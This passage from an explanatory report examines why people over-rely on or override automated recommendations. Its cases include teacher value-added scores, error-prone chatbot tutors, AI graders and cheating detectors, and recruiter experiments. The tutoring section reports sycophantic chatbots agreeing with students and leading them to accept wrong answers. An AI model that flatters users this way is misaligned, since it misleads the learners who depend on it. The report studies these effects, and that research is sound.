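SAS treated its code as a trade secret and would not show it even to the district. The district admitted that it did not verify or audit the scores. The teachers' expert had far more access to the code than any teacher would have, but he couldn't reproduce the scores. When someone found an error, the district would not promptly correct it. It explained that changing one teacher's data would mean paying to rerun the analysis for everyone, which could change all the other teachers' reports.

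A principal who accepted a miscalculated score was therefore not over-relying on it in the sense used here, because the principal had no way to find the error. The district made the mistake of basing dismissals on a number that nobody in the district could check. Principals could still judge whether a score made sense for a particular class. Education Week (2017) reported that teachers of high-achieving students and of students learning English were at risk of lower scores, and a principal would know who taught those classes.

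District policy discouraged principals from using that knowledge. In 2012 the district set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, and it defined effectiveness by the value-added scores. It evaluated principals partly on whether the district met this goal. The teachers also alleged that supervisors had to align their ratings of classroom teaching with the scores. The district denied this, and the court did not resolve the dispute. If the allegation was true, a poor classroom rating that matched a poor score was not independent evidence that the teacher was ineffective.

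Even so, most low-scoring teachers kept their jobs. Between 20% and 25% of the teachers rated ineffective left in each of the first three years, far short of the 85% that the goal implied. The figures don't show whether principals resisted the scores or whether dismissals took a long time.

The district argued that the score was only one factor a hearing officer might consider before a dismissal. The court found it hard to believe that an officer could freely disregard the score the district itself used to identify ineffective teachers. The union's president identified 12 members whose permanent contracts the district had moved to end over low scores. All 12 resigned, retired or accepted another post without going through the termination proceedings, so a review at the end of the process did little for them.

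The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas allowed the teachers to pursue their claim that the secrecy denied them a fair chance to contest dismissal. It rejected their other constitutional claims, including that using the scores was irrational. One of the teachers' own experts had agreed that the scores correlated with effectiveness, if effectiveness means raising test results. Even when scores are informative on average, a particular teacher may be unable to show that hers is wrong.

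The parties settled in October 2017, before a final ruling on the remaining claim. The district agreed to stop using the system and to pay $237,000 towards the union's legal fees, as reported in American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017).

### When overriding makes decisions worse

A manager's freedom to override such systems has drawbacks, even though both court cases might suggest that managers should use it more often. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) measured these drawbacks at a car parts retailer, where merchants could change the decisions of a data-driven tool. Companies usually allow this because a merchant may know something that is missing from the data.

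Overall, the merchants' overrides significantly reduced profitability. Merchants did worse than the tool with mature or declining products, but better with products whose sales were still growing. One likely reason is that a tool has less sales history to learn from when a product is new, so the merchant's own knowledge adds more.

People can therefore be good at overriding some recommendations even when their overrides lose money overall. For example, if overrides gained $2 on each of 30 growing products and lost $3 on each of 70 older ones, the company would lose $150 in total. Banning overrides would avoid that loss, but allowing them only for the growing products would gain the company $60.

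The experiment concerned products, so applying it to staff is speculative. By analogy, a manager's judgement might add most when the system has little relevant data about an employee, such as one who has just changed roles, and least when it has a long record of the employee doing the same work.

A Swedish study offers closer evidence on decisions about people. At the country's Public Employment Service, an algorithm used jobseekers' predicted risk of unemployment to recommend who should join a support programme, and caseworkers could depart from its advice. Because jobseekers were matched with caseworkers more or less at random, the study could estimate the effect of those departures. They made the allocation worse at reaching both the people most at risk and the people a programme would help most.

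The person most likely to stay unemployed is not necessarily the one who would gain most from a course. Likewise, even if a system correctly predicts that an employee will perform poorly, the manager still has to decide whether to dismiss, retrain or move that person. Dismissal removes the chance to find out whether retraining or moving them would have worked.

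## Do learners and teachers in online courses accept wrong outputs?

Recruiters and managers usually have information about the job or the employee that a system lacks. Learners have no such advantage and may be unable to tell that a chatbot's answer is wrong without looking it up. Teachers know the subject, so when they accept a wrong mark or a false accusation of cheating, it is more likely because they didn't check it or because the system gave them nothing to check.

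Researchers have run most experiments on campuses, in schools or on websites built to resemble an online course, rather than in online courses that people had signed up for.

### Planted errors in a chatbot tutor

Li, Song and colleagues (2025) came closest to imitating an online course in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* They built a chatbot that taught introductory statistics and put it on a site similar to Coursera, a large online course platform. Li's university, Stevens Institute of Technology, describes the set-up in *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025). The 177 participants, who were college students and adult learners, worked through practice problems and asked the chatbot for help when they wanted it. The researchers had programmed it to make specific factual errors about the topic. Participants also had an online textbook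 and search engines. Every answer had a button for reporting problems, and the researchers paid a small bonus for reports.

On average, learners had about a 15% chance of successfully reporting a chatbot error. Those who encountered errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% on the same problems for a group whose chatbot made no errors. If the groups were otherwise alike, the errors at least halved the number of problems learners got right.

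The reporting rate probably understates how many errors people noticed, since a learner can doubt an answer and move on without reporting it. But the practice scores suggest that most learners who were given a wrong answer used it. The study was quasi-experimental, which usually means that researchers did not assign people to groups entirely at random. Differences between the groups may therefore explain part of the gap, though they would have to be large to explain all of it.

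Some participants checked an answer only if it conflicted with what they already knew. This works badly for beginners, because a learner who doesn't know what a standard deviation is will notice no conflict, and one who misunderstands it may find that a wrong answer confirms the mistake. Other participants assumed that the chatbot's answers were more reliable than their own knowledge, partly because the answers were fluent and sounded confident. Participants who trusted the chatbot less reported its errors more often.

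Practice scores fell further among people who knew less about statistics and among women. Non-native English speakers and people who had used chatbots less reported fewer errors, although this doesn't settle whether AI literacy protects adults at work. Li suggests keeping the chatbot out of the first lessons on a concept and introducing it once learners know the basics.

### Errors that learners can and cannot see

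*Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) examined a language model's feedback on statistics exams and separated errors that mainly annoy students from errors that mislead them. In one case, the model invented birds and fish when commenting on a question about dog and cat owners, which most students would notice. In six others, it discussed two measures of correlation, Pearson's and Spearman's, without mentioning that Spearman's also works for ranked data. A student who didn't already know this would not notice the omission.

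Noticing an error can even help learners. Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Hallucinate*, randomly assigned 252 learners on an online maths tutoring platform to receive feedback that was always right, wrong half the time or always wrong, or to receive no feedback. Both the always-right and always-wrong groups improved significantly more than the group with no feedback. The researchers think learners in the always-wrong group noticed the errors, spent longer on the feedback and thought harder about the problems.

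The group whose feedback was wrong half the time showed no significant improvement. A significant result in one group and a non-significant result in another do not show that the groups differed, so this finding does not establish that learners do worst with a partly reliable tutor because they can neither trust nor dismiss it. A tutor that is wrong only occasionally is a different case, since learners have little reason to expect the next error.

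Learners in Steinbach's experiment who had more prior knowledge were better at recognising wrong feedback, but prior knowledge did not significantly change how feedback affected learning. This complicates the finding about beginners. The tasks may explain the difference from Li's results. Steinbach's learners received feedback on 12 set problems and answered the same test questions before and after, while Li's decided for themselves what to ask and when to believe the answer.

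In *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, Bo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) tested a tutor based on GPT-4, a model now several generations old, with 199 computer science students in a real course on a Canadian campus. The students first answered a hard multiple-answer database question alone, then revised their answers with the tutor's help. The tutor handled the question badly, which nobody had planned. The students' marks fell by an average of 0.10 out of 1, while their confidence in their answers rose by 0.94 points on a seven-point scale.

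Before the experiment, these students rated their trust in chatbots' accuracy at 3.15 out of 7, below the midpoint, but this general distrust evidently did not help them recognize which answers to reject. Students who saw a reminder at the end of each response to verify the information lost 0.05 marks, compared with 0.14 for the others. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

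Bo and colleagues partly blame sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with its user. Students often asked whether a particular option was correct, which invites agreement. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), 24 students used two chatbots to debug machine-learning models, one designed to be more agreeable. They relied on both about equally, but accepted irrelevant or incorrect advice more often from the agreeable one, which also did less to correct their misconceptions. In interviews, 71% said they noticed no difference. The sample is small, but every student used both chatbots, so differences between people can't explain the result.

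Changing how the chatbot writes has only partly helped. In a follow-up study, *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) found that shorter answers made errors of logic easier to detect but did not lead learners to consult other sources. Learners adopted fewer wrong answers from a chatbot that always expressed uncertainty, but the effects on learning were mixed. If every answer comes with the same doubt, learners still don't know which ones to check, and those who stop using the chatbot also lose its correct explanations.

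### Losing the learning while getting the answers right

Learners can also be worse off when they accept correct answers. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested this with nearly a thousand high-school maths students in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025). The experiment took place in classrooms, not in an online course. FutureEd, an American education think tank, says the classrooms were in Turkey.

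Some students practised with GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. Others used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model, GPT-4, but had instructions designed to protect learning. The sessions covered about 15% of the maths curriculum in each of three grades. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports that students performed 48% better in practice with GPT Base and 127% better with GPT Tutor than students who had no AI.

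When the researchers then took the AI away for the exam, students who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than students who had never had AI access. GPT Tutor's safeguards largely prevented this loss. Practice scores can therefore be misleading. Suppose students without AI averaged 40 in practice and 60 in the exam. Given the percentage differences in the study, GPT Base users would average about 59 in practice and 50 in the exam, while GPT Tutor users would average about 91 in practice and roughly 60 in the exam.

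A student who copies a correct solution from the tutor may still be unable to solve the next problem alone. This is not over-reliance in the sense used here, because the student has not accepted a false answer. Making the tutor more accurate would not fix the lost learning, and could make copying more attractive.

Relying on AI while learning may make its errors harder to catch later. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*, co-author Hamsa Bastani worries that people who use generative AI as a crutch won't build the skills they need to use it effectively. For example, someone who never learned to solve an equation will find it hard to check a model's solution.

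### Teachers who are shown a mark

Many teachers say they check what models produce. In interviews for *Don't Forget the Teachers* (2025), educators described using models mainly for material they could review before students saw it. A teacher in *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (2025) compared an AI grader to a new teaching assistant, with the teacher still making the final decision. But such accounts may not match behaviour, as in the Joint Research Centre's experiment.

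In one UK classroom trial, tutors reviewed messages drafted by LearnLM, a Google model, before pupils received them. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports that tutors flagged factual errors in five of 3,617 drafts, or about 0.1%. One draft gave the highest common factor of 6 and 9 as 2, and the tutor changed it to 3. Five errors are too few to show how reliably tutors catch mistakes, and the count excludes any they missed.

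In a much larger experiment, researchers randomly assigned more than 1,300 teachers in Greece to grade student work that came with a deliberately incorrect score, according to PsyPost, a psychology news site. They told some teachers that the score came from an AI system and others that it came from a colleague. The work was identical, so any difference in the final marks had to come from the label.

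Teachers were more likely to accept an unfairly harsh score when they thought AI had produced it. The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers* reports that the "grading fairness gap", presumably the difference between the mark a teacher gave and the mark the work deserved, was 22% larger when the score was labelled as AI-generated. On that reading, for example, if teachers marked work 10 points too low when they believed a colleague had set the score, they would mark it about 12 points too low when they believed AI had.

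This is the automation bias that the Dutch experiments on teachers' contracts looked for and did not find. The results may differ because the Greek teachers were judging the kind of work they routinely mark, and may have seen the AI score as more consistent than a colleague's. The 22% figure compares two labels, so it doesn't measure how far a wrong score moves teachers compared with no score. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali (2026), in *Teacher Biases and AI*, registered a follow-up trial that could measure this because it includes teachers who grade without AI. They planned to finish it in July 2026.

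The harsh scores in the Greek experiment were artificial, but current models can also mark harshly. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) compared seven models' marks with teaching assistants' marks on up to 56 student projects. Every model gave lower marks on average, with gaps from 6 points out of 100 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 48 for GPT-6 Sol. The comparison was imperfect because the models used a slightly different marking scheme and had no report on whether the students' code ran. The assistants may also have been generous.

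The model with the smallest average gap was harder to correct than Claude Opus 5.5, which marked 41 points too low on average but had the strongest correlation with the assistants' marks, at 0.74. Adding about 41 points to every Opus mark would remove much of the error. A teacher who looked only at Opus's ranking would see that better projects generally ranked higher, and could miss that the marks were far too low. Haiku's correlation was only 0.46, so its errors varied more from student to student, and no single adjustment would correct them.

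AI systems can also give marks that are too high. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026), an AI system marked 20 handwritten university exams, each out of 20 marks, and gave an average of 0.68 marks more than the human grader. Marks for individual papers could differ by about two, enough to change a student's grade. The study concludes that AI should not replace human marking for students near a grade boundary. Limiting review to those students may save less work than it appears to, because if the boundaries are four marks apart, every paper between two of them is within two marks of one.

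Checking feedback one essay at a time also misses some errors. FutureEd describes research by Stanford's Mei Tan and colleagues in which models gave some groups of students more praise and less criticism for identical essays. The difference was hard to notice in any single piece of feedback but clear across hundreds. A teacher could review each comment carefully, find them all defensible and still pass on the bias.

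### How AI detectors accuse innocent students

Teachers also use AI detectors, which give scores meant to show whether a student used AI. In a poll cited in The Independent's *What happens when students are falsely accused of cheating using AI?*, 43% of American teachers of grades six to twelve said they had used a detector in the 2024/25 school year. Plagiarism software compares an essay with existing texts, so a teacher can open the source and see whether the student copied it. An AI detector gives the teacher no source to check, because it looks for stylistic patterns common in AI-written text, and some people write that way themselves.

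The harm from false flags depends on how many students used AI. Suppose 1,000 students submit essays, and AI wrote 50 of them. A detector that catches 80% of the AI-written essays will flag 40. If it wrongly flags 2% of the other 950, it will also flag 19 that students wrote themselves. Of the 59 flagged students, 19, or 32%, are innocent. A flagged student is therefore 68% likely to be guilty, but a tutor who hears that the detector is wrong about only 2% of honest essays may assume the figure is 98%.

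The answer changes greatly with the assumptions. In each row below, the detector still catches 80% of the AI-written essays:

| AI-written essays per 1,000 | Honest essays wrongly flagged | Guilty students flagged | Innocent students flagged | Innocent share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2% | 40 | 19 | 32% |
| 50 | 16% | 40 | 152 | 79% |
| 100 | 2% | 80 | 18 | 18% |
| 500 | 2% | 400 | 10 | 2% |

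The 16% rate is plausible. In a 2025 study, the detector GPTZero wrongly flagged about that share of human essays, according to Qazinform's *AI detectors wrongly flag human writing, raising concerns for universities*, which summarises an analysis in *Nature*. The last row may be realistic too. InDaily's *More than half of university assignments use AI. How should unis respond?* (2026) reports that Turnitin, whose detector many universities use, found some AI use in 53.6% of recent Australian submissions. In 10% of submissions, it classed more than 80% of the text as AI-written. However, these figures include the detector's mistakes. CQUniversity's *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI* adds that a high score may reflect AI use that the student disclosed, which is not necessarily misconduct.

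When AI use is common, most flags will be right, and staff will have good reason to trust the detector. A wrongly flagged student is then worse off, because the tutor has seen so many correct flags. The number of wrong flags also grows with the number of essays. According to Token Runner's *Detectors Out* (2026), Washington State University ran nearly 150,000 assignments through a detector in one term. The university estimated that, at a false-flag rate of 1%, almost 1,500 of them had probably been flagged wrongly.

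AI detectors wrongly flag some groups of students more often than others. Qazinform also cites a Stanford study in which detectors mislabelled as AI-written more than half of the English essays that Chinese students had written before ChatGPT existed. The detectors were much more accurate on American students' essays.

Running a second detector is of limited help, because two programs that look for similar patterns may make the same mistake. When they disagree, the tutor has no obvious way to decide between them. Daily Maverick's *Turning off AI detection software is the right call for SA universities* (2025) describes a student who paid for a second opinion and found that the two programs flagged different parts of her essay. Both also flagged questions that her professor had set, though not the same ones. At Adelphi University in New York, Turnitin rated an essay 100% AI-generated, while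 two other detectors rated it entirely human. Tan and Cheong's *Fuss over AI detectors in university assessments is unnecessary* reports that a court annulled the university's finding in January 2026.

### The accusations at Australian Catholic University

*University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025) describes what happened when Australian Catholic University acted on such flags. Internal documents showed nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct there in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. One nursing student waited six months for the university to clear her. During that time her transcript read "results withheld", which she believes is partly why she did not get a graduate job.

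A university accused a paramedic student of using AI, based on a Turnitin report that rated 84% of his essay as AI-written. He produced dozens of pages of evidence. When he asked the university for more evidence, it sent him his essay again without the highlighting. Integrity officers had also asked students for their notes and internet search histories, a practice the university says it has ended.

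Tania Broadley, a deputy vice-chancellor, called the figures "substantially overstated". She said the university dismissed about a quarter of all referrals, and immediately dismissed any case in which Turnitin's detector was the only evidence. About half of confirmed breaches involved AI. She acknowledged that some investigations had taken too long and expressed regret for the effect on students. The university would not say how many students it had wrongly accused.

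The two sets of figures are consistent only if most referrals ended in neither a confirmed breach nor a dismissal. If 90% of the 6,000 referrals concerned AI, about 600 concerned something else. Those 600 could include at most 600 confirmed breaches, so if they made up half of all confirmed breaches, the university confirmed at most 1,200. Adding the 1,500 cases it would have dismissed still leaves more than half of the referrals unexplained. Some may have ended in warnings, or begun as AI cases and ended as findings of plagiarism. Or, as Broadley said, the original figures may be too high.

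Her account of immediate dismissals is also hard to reconcile with emails and documents indicating that the university regularly relied on the report alone. Australian Catholic University had warned staff in a notice, *Turnitin AI detection false positive risks*, that the score does not itself show misconduct and that they should review the work further. Turnitin gave similar advice. The university knew of problems with the detector for more than a year before abandoning it in March 2025.

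Further review takes time and evidence, and the university's complaints team cited many referrals and too few staff. Leah Kaufmann, an academic there and a union official, said that colleagues were struggling to keep up and generally knew little about AI. Staff could have questioned a student about the essay or compared it with earlier work, but they could not see how an 84% score was produced, just as Houston's principals could not recalculate a teacher's rating.

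Staff can pursue a case even when they know the detector is unreliable. The University of Melbourne Student Union reports a hearing of about five minutes in which staff asked a student only why the writing might have come up as AI-generated. The student was then told that the staff knew how unreliable the technology was, and the university dropped the allegation the following week. The University of Melbourne's *Turnitin's AI writing detection tool* says that high scores do not automatically lead to allegations, but in this case someone still decided to call the student to a hearing.

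## Why does checking stop, and when is it reasonable to follow the system?

Checking a recommendation takes time, and when a system is usually right, most checks change nothing. A reviewer who skips some checks may be making a sensible choice, even though some of the unchecked recommendations will be wrong.

### A model of the decision to check

Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, models this choice mathematically. A job candidate is either good or bad, and a machine gives them a score, s, between 0 and 1. The reviewer can rely on the score or investigate, which always reveals the truth. A right decision is worth 1 to the reviewer, and investigating subtracts C from that value, so if C is 0.2, a reviewer who investigates gives up a fifth of it.

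The number a measures the machine's precision. Good candidates' scores follow the probability density a·s^(a−1), and bad candidates' scores follow its mirror image, a·(1−s)^(a−1). When a is 1, every score is equally likely for both kinds of candidate, so the score doesn't help tell them apart. As a rises, good candidates' scores bunch towards 1 and bad candidates' towards 0.

Before seeing the score, the reviewer knows only the share of candidates who are good, p. Bayes' rule combines this with the score to give the posterior, which is the probability that this particular candidate is good:

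posterior = p·s^(a−1) / [p·s^(a−1) + (1−p)·(1−s)^(a−1)]

A reviewer who relies on the score picks the likelier answer. If the posterior is 0.9, the reviewer accepts the candidate and runs a 10% risk of being wrong. If the effort of checking, C, is 0.2 on a scale where a wrong decision counts as 1, removing that risk isn't worth the effort. If the posterior is 0.7, the risk is 30%, and a check is worth it. In general, the reviewer checks only when the posterior lies between C and 1−C.

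Dell'Acqua gives no numerical example, but we can build one from his formulas. Suppose half the candidates are good and C is 0.2. The simplest case is a = 2, where the posterior equals the score and all scores are equally common. The reviewer checks scores between 0.2 and 0.8, which is 60% of cases, and gets all of them right. In the other 40%, the likelier answer is wrong 10% of the time on average, so the reviewer and the machine together get 4% of all cases wrong.

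For any a above 1, the joint error rate is:

joint error = (1 / (1 + 4^(1/(a−1))))^a

The 4 is (1−C)/C, the odds at which the reviewer stops checking. The whole expression is the chance that a bad candidate scores high enough that the reviewer doesn't check. A good candidate has the same chance of scoring low enough that the reviewer doesn't check.

| Precision (a) | Machine alone is right | Cases checked | Errors among unchecked cases | Reviewer plus machine are right |
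|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100% | – | 100% |
| 1.5 | 65% | 90% | 14% | 98.6% |
| 2 | 75% | 60% | 10% | 96.0% |
| 2.5 | 82% | 39% | 7% | 95.7% |
| 3 | 88% | 26% | 5% | 96.3% |
| 4 | 94% | 12% | 3% | 97.8% |

As the machine improves, the reviewer leaves more cases unchecked, but a smaller share of those cases are wrong. At first the drop in checking has the larger effect, so the combined accuracy of the reviewer and machine falls. Once the reviewer is skipping most cases, further improvements in the machine raise combined accuracy again.

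Every improvement in the machine benefits the reviewer. For every 100 candidates, replacing a worthless machine with one that is right 82% of the time saves 61 checks but leads to about four more errors. The reviewer values the saved checks as much as about 12 right decisions, but a wrongly rejected candidate gets nothing from the saved time. The employer may also disagree with the reviewer about how much an error matters. If a right decision is worth five times as much to the employer as to the reviewer, the employer would want a check whenever the risk of error exceeds 4%. With a = 2, the employer would want 92% of cases checked, while the reviewer checks 60%.

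### What happens when checking is fallible

The model depends heavily on the assumption that a check always reveals the truth. A worthless machine leads to perfect decisions only because the reviewer then investigates every candidate and never makes a mistake. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that with fallible checks, the curve of joint accuracy against machine accuracy would be J-shaped, ending higher than it starts. For example, if checks were right 90% of the time, joint accuracy would be 90% with a worthless machine, 87% with one that is right 75% of the time, and 92% with one that is right 88% of the time. When a check is less reliable than the score in front of the reviewer, even a check that takes no effort should not change the decision.

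The reviewer also has to know how good the machine is. Suppose a machine is right 75% of the time, but the reviewer believes it is right 88% of the time. With perfect checks, the reviewer would check only a third of cases instead of 60%, and joint accuracy would fall from 96% to 89%. Dell'Acqua proves that in his model algorithm aversion makes decisions more accurate, because a reviewer who underestimates the machine checks more. He notes that this result, too, depends on perfect checks. A reviewer who is overconfident as well as distrustful could replace a good recommendation with a worse judgement.

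### The experiment with 181 recruiters

Dell'Acqua tested his theory on 181 professional recruiters. He hired them through a freelancing website for an hour's work at their usual rate, with a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each recruiter looked at 44 applications for a software engineering job, one at a time, and decided whether to interview each applicant. Dell'Acqua told them to consider only mathematical ability. He had built the applications from an OECD survey that tests adults' skills, so he knew each person's maths score and could mark every decision as right or wrong.

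He randomly assigned recruiters to work alone or with one of three systems, and told those with a system roughly how accurate it was. The first 12 applications were practice, with feedback after each decision. The main results come from the other 32 applications and the 162 recruiters who passed an attention check. The accuracy and time figures below are his estimated effects added to the averages for recruiters who worked alone.

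| System | System alone is right | Recruiters followed it | Recruiters were right | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 72.3% | 20 |
| Weaker | about 75% | 53% | 75.4% | 30 |
| Better | about 85% | 74% | 74.4% | 19 |
| Perfect | 100% | 85% | 84.8% | 19 |

Recruiters with the weaker system were right one percentage point more often than those with the better one, but chance could easily explain that gap (p = 0.52). Dell'Acqua's conclusion that the weaker system led to better decisions relies more on a second measure, a ten-point scale that also reflected recruiters' confidence. Recruiters working alone averaged 7.08 on it. The weaker system added about 0.3 points and the better one about 0.1, a difference on the border of statistical significance (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the adjustments).

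The difference in time is much clearer, but it only partly fits the model. Recruiters with the better system spent less time than those with the weaker one. But the model implies that people with no useful advice should check the most, and recruiters working alone spent about as long on each application as those with the better system. Recruiters with the weaker system were the exception, spending about 50% longer than the other groups. Perhaps hearing that the system had made "some mistakes" prompted them to look for more. Dell'Acqua's other measure of effort, the number of times recruiters clicked to reveal information, did not differ significantly between the groups.

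The rates at which recruiters followed the systems are harder to interpret. Combined with the accuracy figures, they imply that recruiters accepted about 48% of the better system's wrong recommendations but only about 5% of the weaker system's, and that they rejected almost a third of the weaker system's correct recommendations. People who were right 72% of the time on their own could hardly have spotted 95% of a system's errors, so the 53% in the table may not measure what it appears to.

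According to Dell'Acqua, most of the weaker system's benefit went to experienced recruiters. The system raised accuracy by 3.1 points among those who said they had considerable HR experience and by 0.4 points among the rest, though the estimates are imprecise and the difference could be due to chance. With the perfect system, experienced recruiters gained less, 10.9 points compared with 16.8 for the rest. Dell'Acqua attributes this to experienced recruiters being more inclined to think for themselves, which helps only if the system makes mistakes.

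### Would the employer do better without the recruiters?

In *Human-AI collaboration*, however, the blogger Jason Collins (2024) concludes from the same results that employers should take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one instead of trying to keep them attentive. Recruiters with the weaker system did about as well as the system would have done alone. Recruiters with the better system were right 74.4% of the time, but would have been right 85% of the time if they had accepted every recommendation.

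The paper's tables support his figures. They also show that recruiters with high-quality AI were right about two percentage points more often than those with no AI, although the difference was not statistically significant. This contradicts a popular account of the experiment in Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, which Collins quotes. Mollick writes that the recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those without AI.

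Collins doubts that a repeat of the experiment would find the same difference in accuracy between the two systems. He points out that the descriptions recruiters read differed in wording as well as in the percentage. The better system had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", while the weaker one had performed "well" and made "some mistakes". Recruiters may have reacted to the wording. If so, an employer could keep them alert by describing a good system more cautiously, without making it worse. Collins is more confident about the results on time and effort.

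Under-reliance reduced the recruiters' accuracy more than over-reliance did, although the experiment is best known as a warning about over-reliance. The clearest case is the group with the perfect system, who got about 15% of decisions wrong by overriding it. Dell'Acqua had told them that its recommendations were right more than 99% of the time, and they had seen it succeed in practice.

Collins's advice works if the employer knows how accurate its system is. Dell'Acqua knew because he had a test score for every applicant. An employer rarely learns how the people it rejected would have performed, so it may not know whether it has bought the 75% system, the 85% system or something worse. The recruiters in his study also had to judge only one measurable skill. If a job requires qualities that the system doesn't measure, a recruiter who departs from its ranking may be weighing those qualities,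 which the accuracy score leaves out.

### When overriding takes extra work

Checking takes Dell'Acqua's reviewers the same effort whether or not they find an error. An employer can also make disagreeing more work than agreeing, for instance by letting reviewers accept a recommendation with one click but requiring written reasons to override it. A reviewer may then notice an error and still let it through. Penalizing reviewers for disagreeing would have a similar effect.

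*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment with 2,784 people that the *International AI Safety Report* cites. Participants checked tables from company reports to judge whether an AI system had extracted the right figure for greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had written the supposed AI suggestions. Some participants only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while others also had to enter the right one.

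Participants who had to enter the right figure let more errors through, but they also changed fewer correct suggestions. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, though the gap disappeared when the researchers allowed for differences between participants.

The extra work therefore changed which mistakes people made more than how many. More than half of the scored suggestions in the experiment were wrong. But if a system is usually right, reviewers have many more chances to make a needless change than to catch an error, so an employer that discourages overrides might see its accuracy figures improve. Its reviewers would also catch fewer errors, though, and catching errors is usually the reason for having a review.

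Paying for accuracy made no significant difference in a study by Beck and colleagues, which offered half the participants a chance at a £0.75 bonus for the most accurate 10%. The bonus may have been too small, or people may already have been doing their best. Participants caught 82% of spelling errors, such as two confused digits, but only 31% of errors that they couldn't recognise without understanding the reporting rules. Making it easier to reject a suggestion does little for someone who can't tell that it is wrong. The researchers suggest having one group judge the suggestions and another correct the rejected ones, so that nobody creates extra work for themselves by rejecting a suggestion.

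### Systems that know something the reviewer doesn't

Following a system makes more sense when it has information the reviewer lacks. In hiring, this can happen when the system has interviewed the applicant.

For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a recruitment firm that randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The jobs were entry-level customer service roles in the Philippines, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025). *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI recruitment, reports that the main comparison covers the 53,660 applications that the firm assigned to a human or AI interviewer without offering a choice.

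Chicago Booth's *AI on the Job* reports that AI interviews led to 12% more job offers, 18% more people starting work and 16% higher retention after 30 days. Professional recruiters had predicted otherwise. If the retention figure counts all applicants, as the other two seem to, people who started work were about equally likely to stay whether an AI or a person had interviewed them. The firm hired more people through AI interviews without an obvious loss of quality, at least over the first month.

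Human recruiters evaluated every interview and made every hiring decision, using the interview and a standardised test. The results therefore support using AI to gather information, but provide little evidence about whether recruiters should accept its judgement of an applicant. Recruiters also took about twice as long to review the notes from AI interviews, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*.

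Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, came closer to testing the AI's judgement. An AI system from the recruitment company micro1 interviewed applicants for 30 to 40 minutes and rated their skills. In the first of two experiments, 1,108 applicants for four technical jobs completed the interview. Some recruiters chose a shortlist using only résumés and an automated résumé score, while others also saw the AI's report. Hiring managers then interviewed the shortlisted candidates without knowing which recruiters had chosen them. Of the candidates shortlisted using the report, 46% passed, compared with 29% of the others.

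Recruiters who saw the report chose people with lower résumé scores and higher AI skill ratings, so they were acting on the ratings. They could have checked the ratings, because each report linked to a video and transcript of the interview, but recruiters on this platform don't usually open the link. Watching an interview takes half an hour, and the ratings seem to have been good enough to make that unnecessary in most cases. A software developer from outside the company reviewed 60 of the system's interviews and agreed with 96.1% of the AI's judgements about whether an applicant had shown any ability in a particular skill.

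The estimates are imprecise because only 140 candidates reached the shortlists. In the second experiment, with 70 shortlisted candidates for one junior job, the pass rate was 20 percentage points higher with AI interviews, but chance could explain the difference (p = 0.149). Three-quarters of the applicants invited to an AI interview never completed it, so some of the gain may have come from losing less motivated people. Passing an interview also does not show how well someone will do the job. Two of the four researchers are affiliated with micro1.

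In *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026), professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool independently scored the same 1,019 recorded interviews with applicants for technology jobs in the United States. The AI's scores were at least twice as good at predicting applicants' career success a year later, measured by whether they had found a job and how senior it was. Recruiters' scores varied with the time of day, and their opinion of an applicant's first answer influenced their scores for the rest.

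A recruiter who has only the recorded interview would probably do better to follow this tool than to override it. But nobody in the experiment made a decision with the tool's help, so the study can't show whether recruiters would have used its scores well. The study's measure of success also depends on other employers' choices, so it would reflect any biases they share with the tool.

Outside hiring, the best-known evidence for following AI suggestions comes from customer support. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, in *Generative AI at Work* (2025), studied more than 5,000 support agents at a company that gradually gave them an AI assistant. The assistant suggested replies, and the agents decided whether to use them. Access to it raised the number of problems agents resolved per hour by about 15% on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents gained most, and the quality of their work also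 improved. The most experienced and skilled agents became only slightly faster, and their quality fell slightly.

The study measured productivity, not how often agents accepted wrong suggestions. The effort of checking could still help explain its results. A novice's own answer is often worse than the suggested one, so accepting the suggestion usually helps, while an expert has less to gain. The agents who benefited most from the suggestions were probably also the least able to recognise a bad one.

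## Why do staff with little power follow the system, and how do they come to trust it?

Checking a recommendation takes effort, and many workers also face consequences for disagreeing with it. A junior recruiter who rejects the software's shortlist may have to explain herself to the manager who bought the software. She probably doesn't control how many applications she has to process in a day, or how her employer judges her work.

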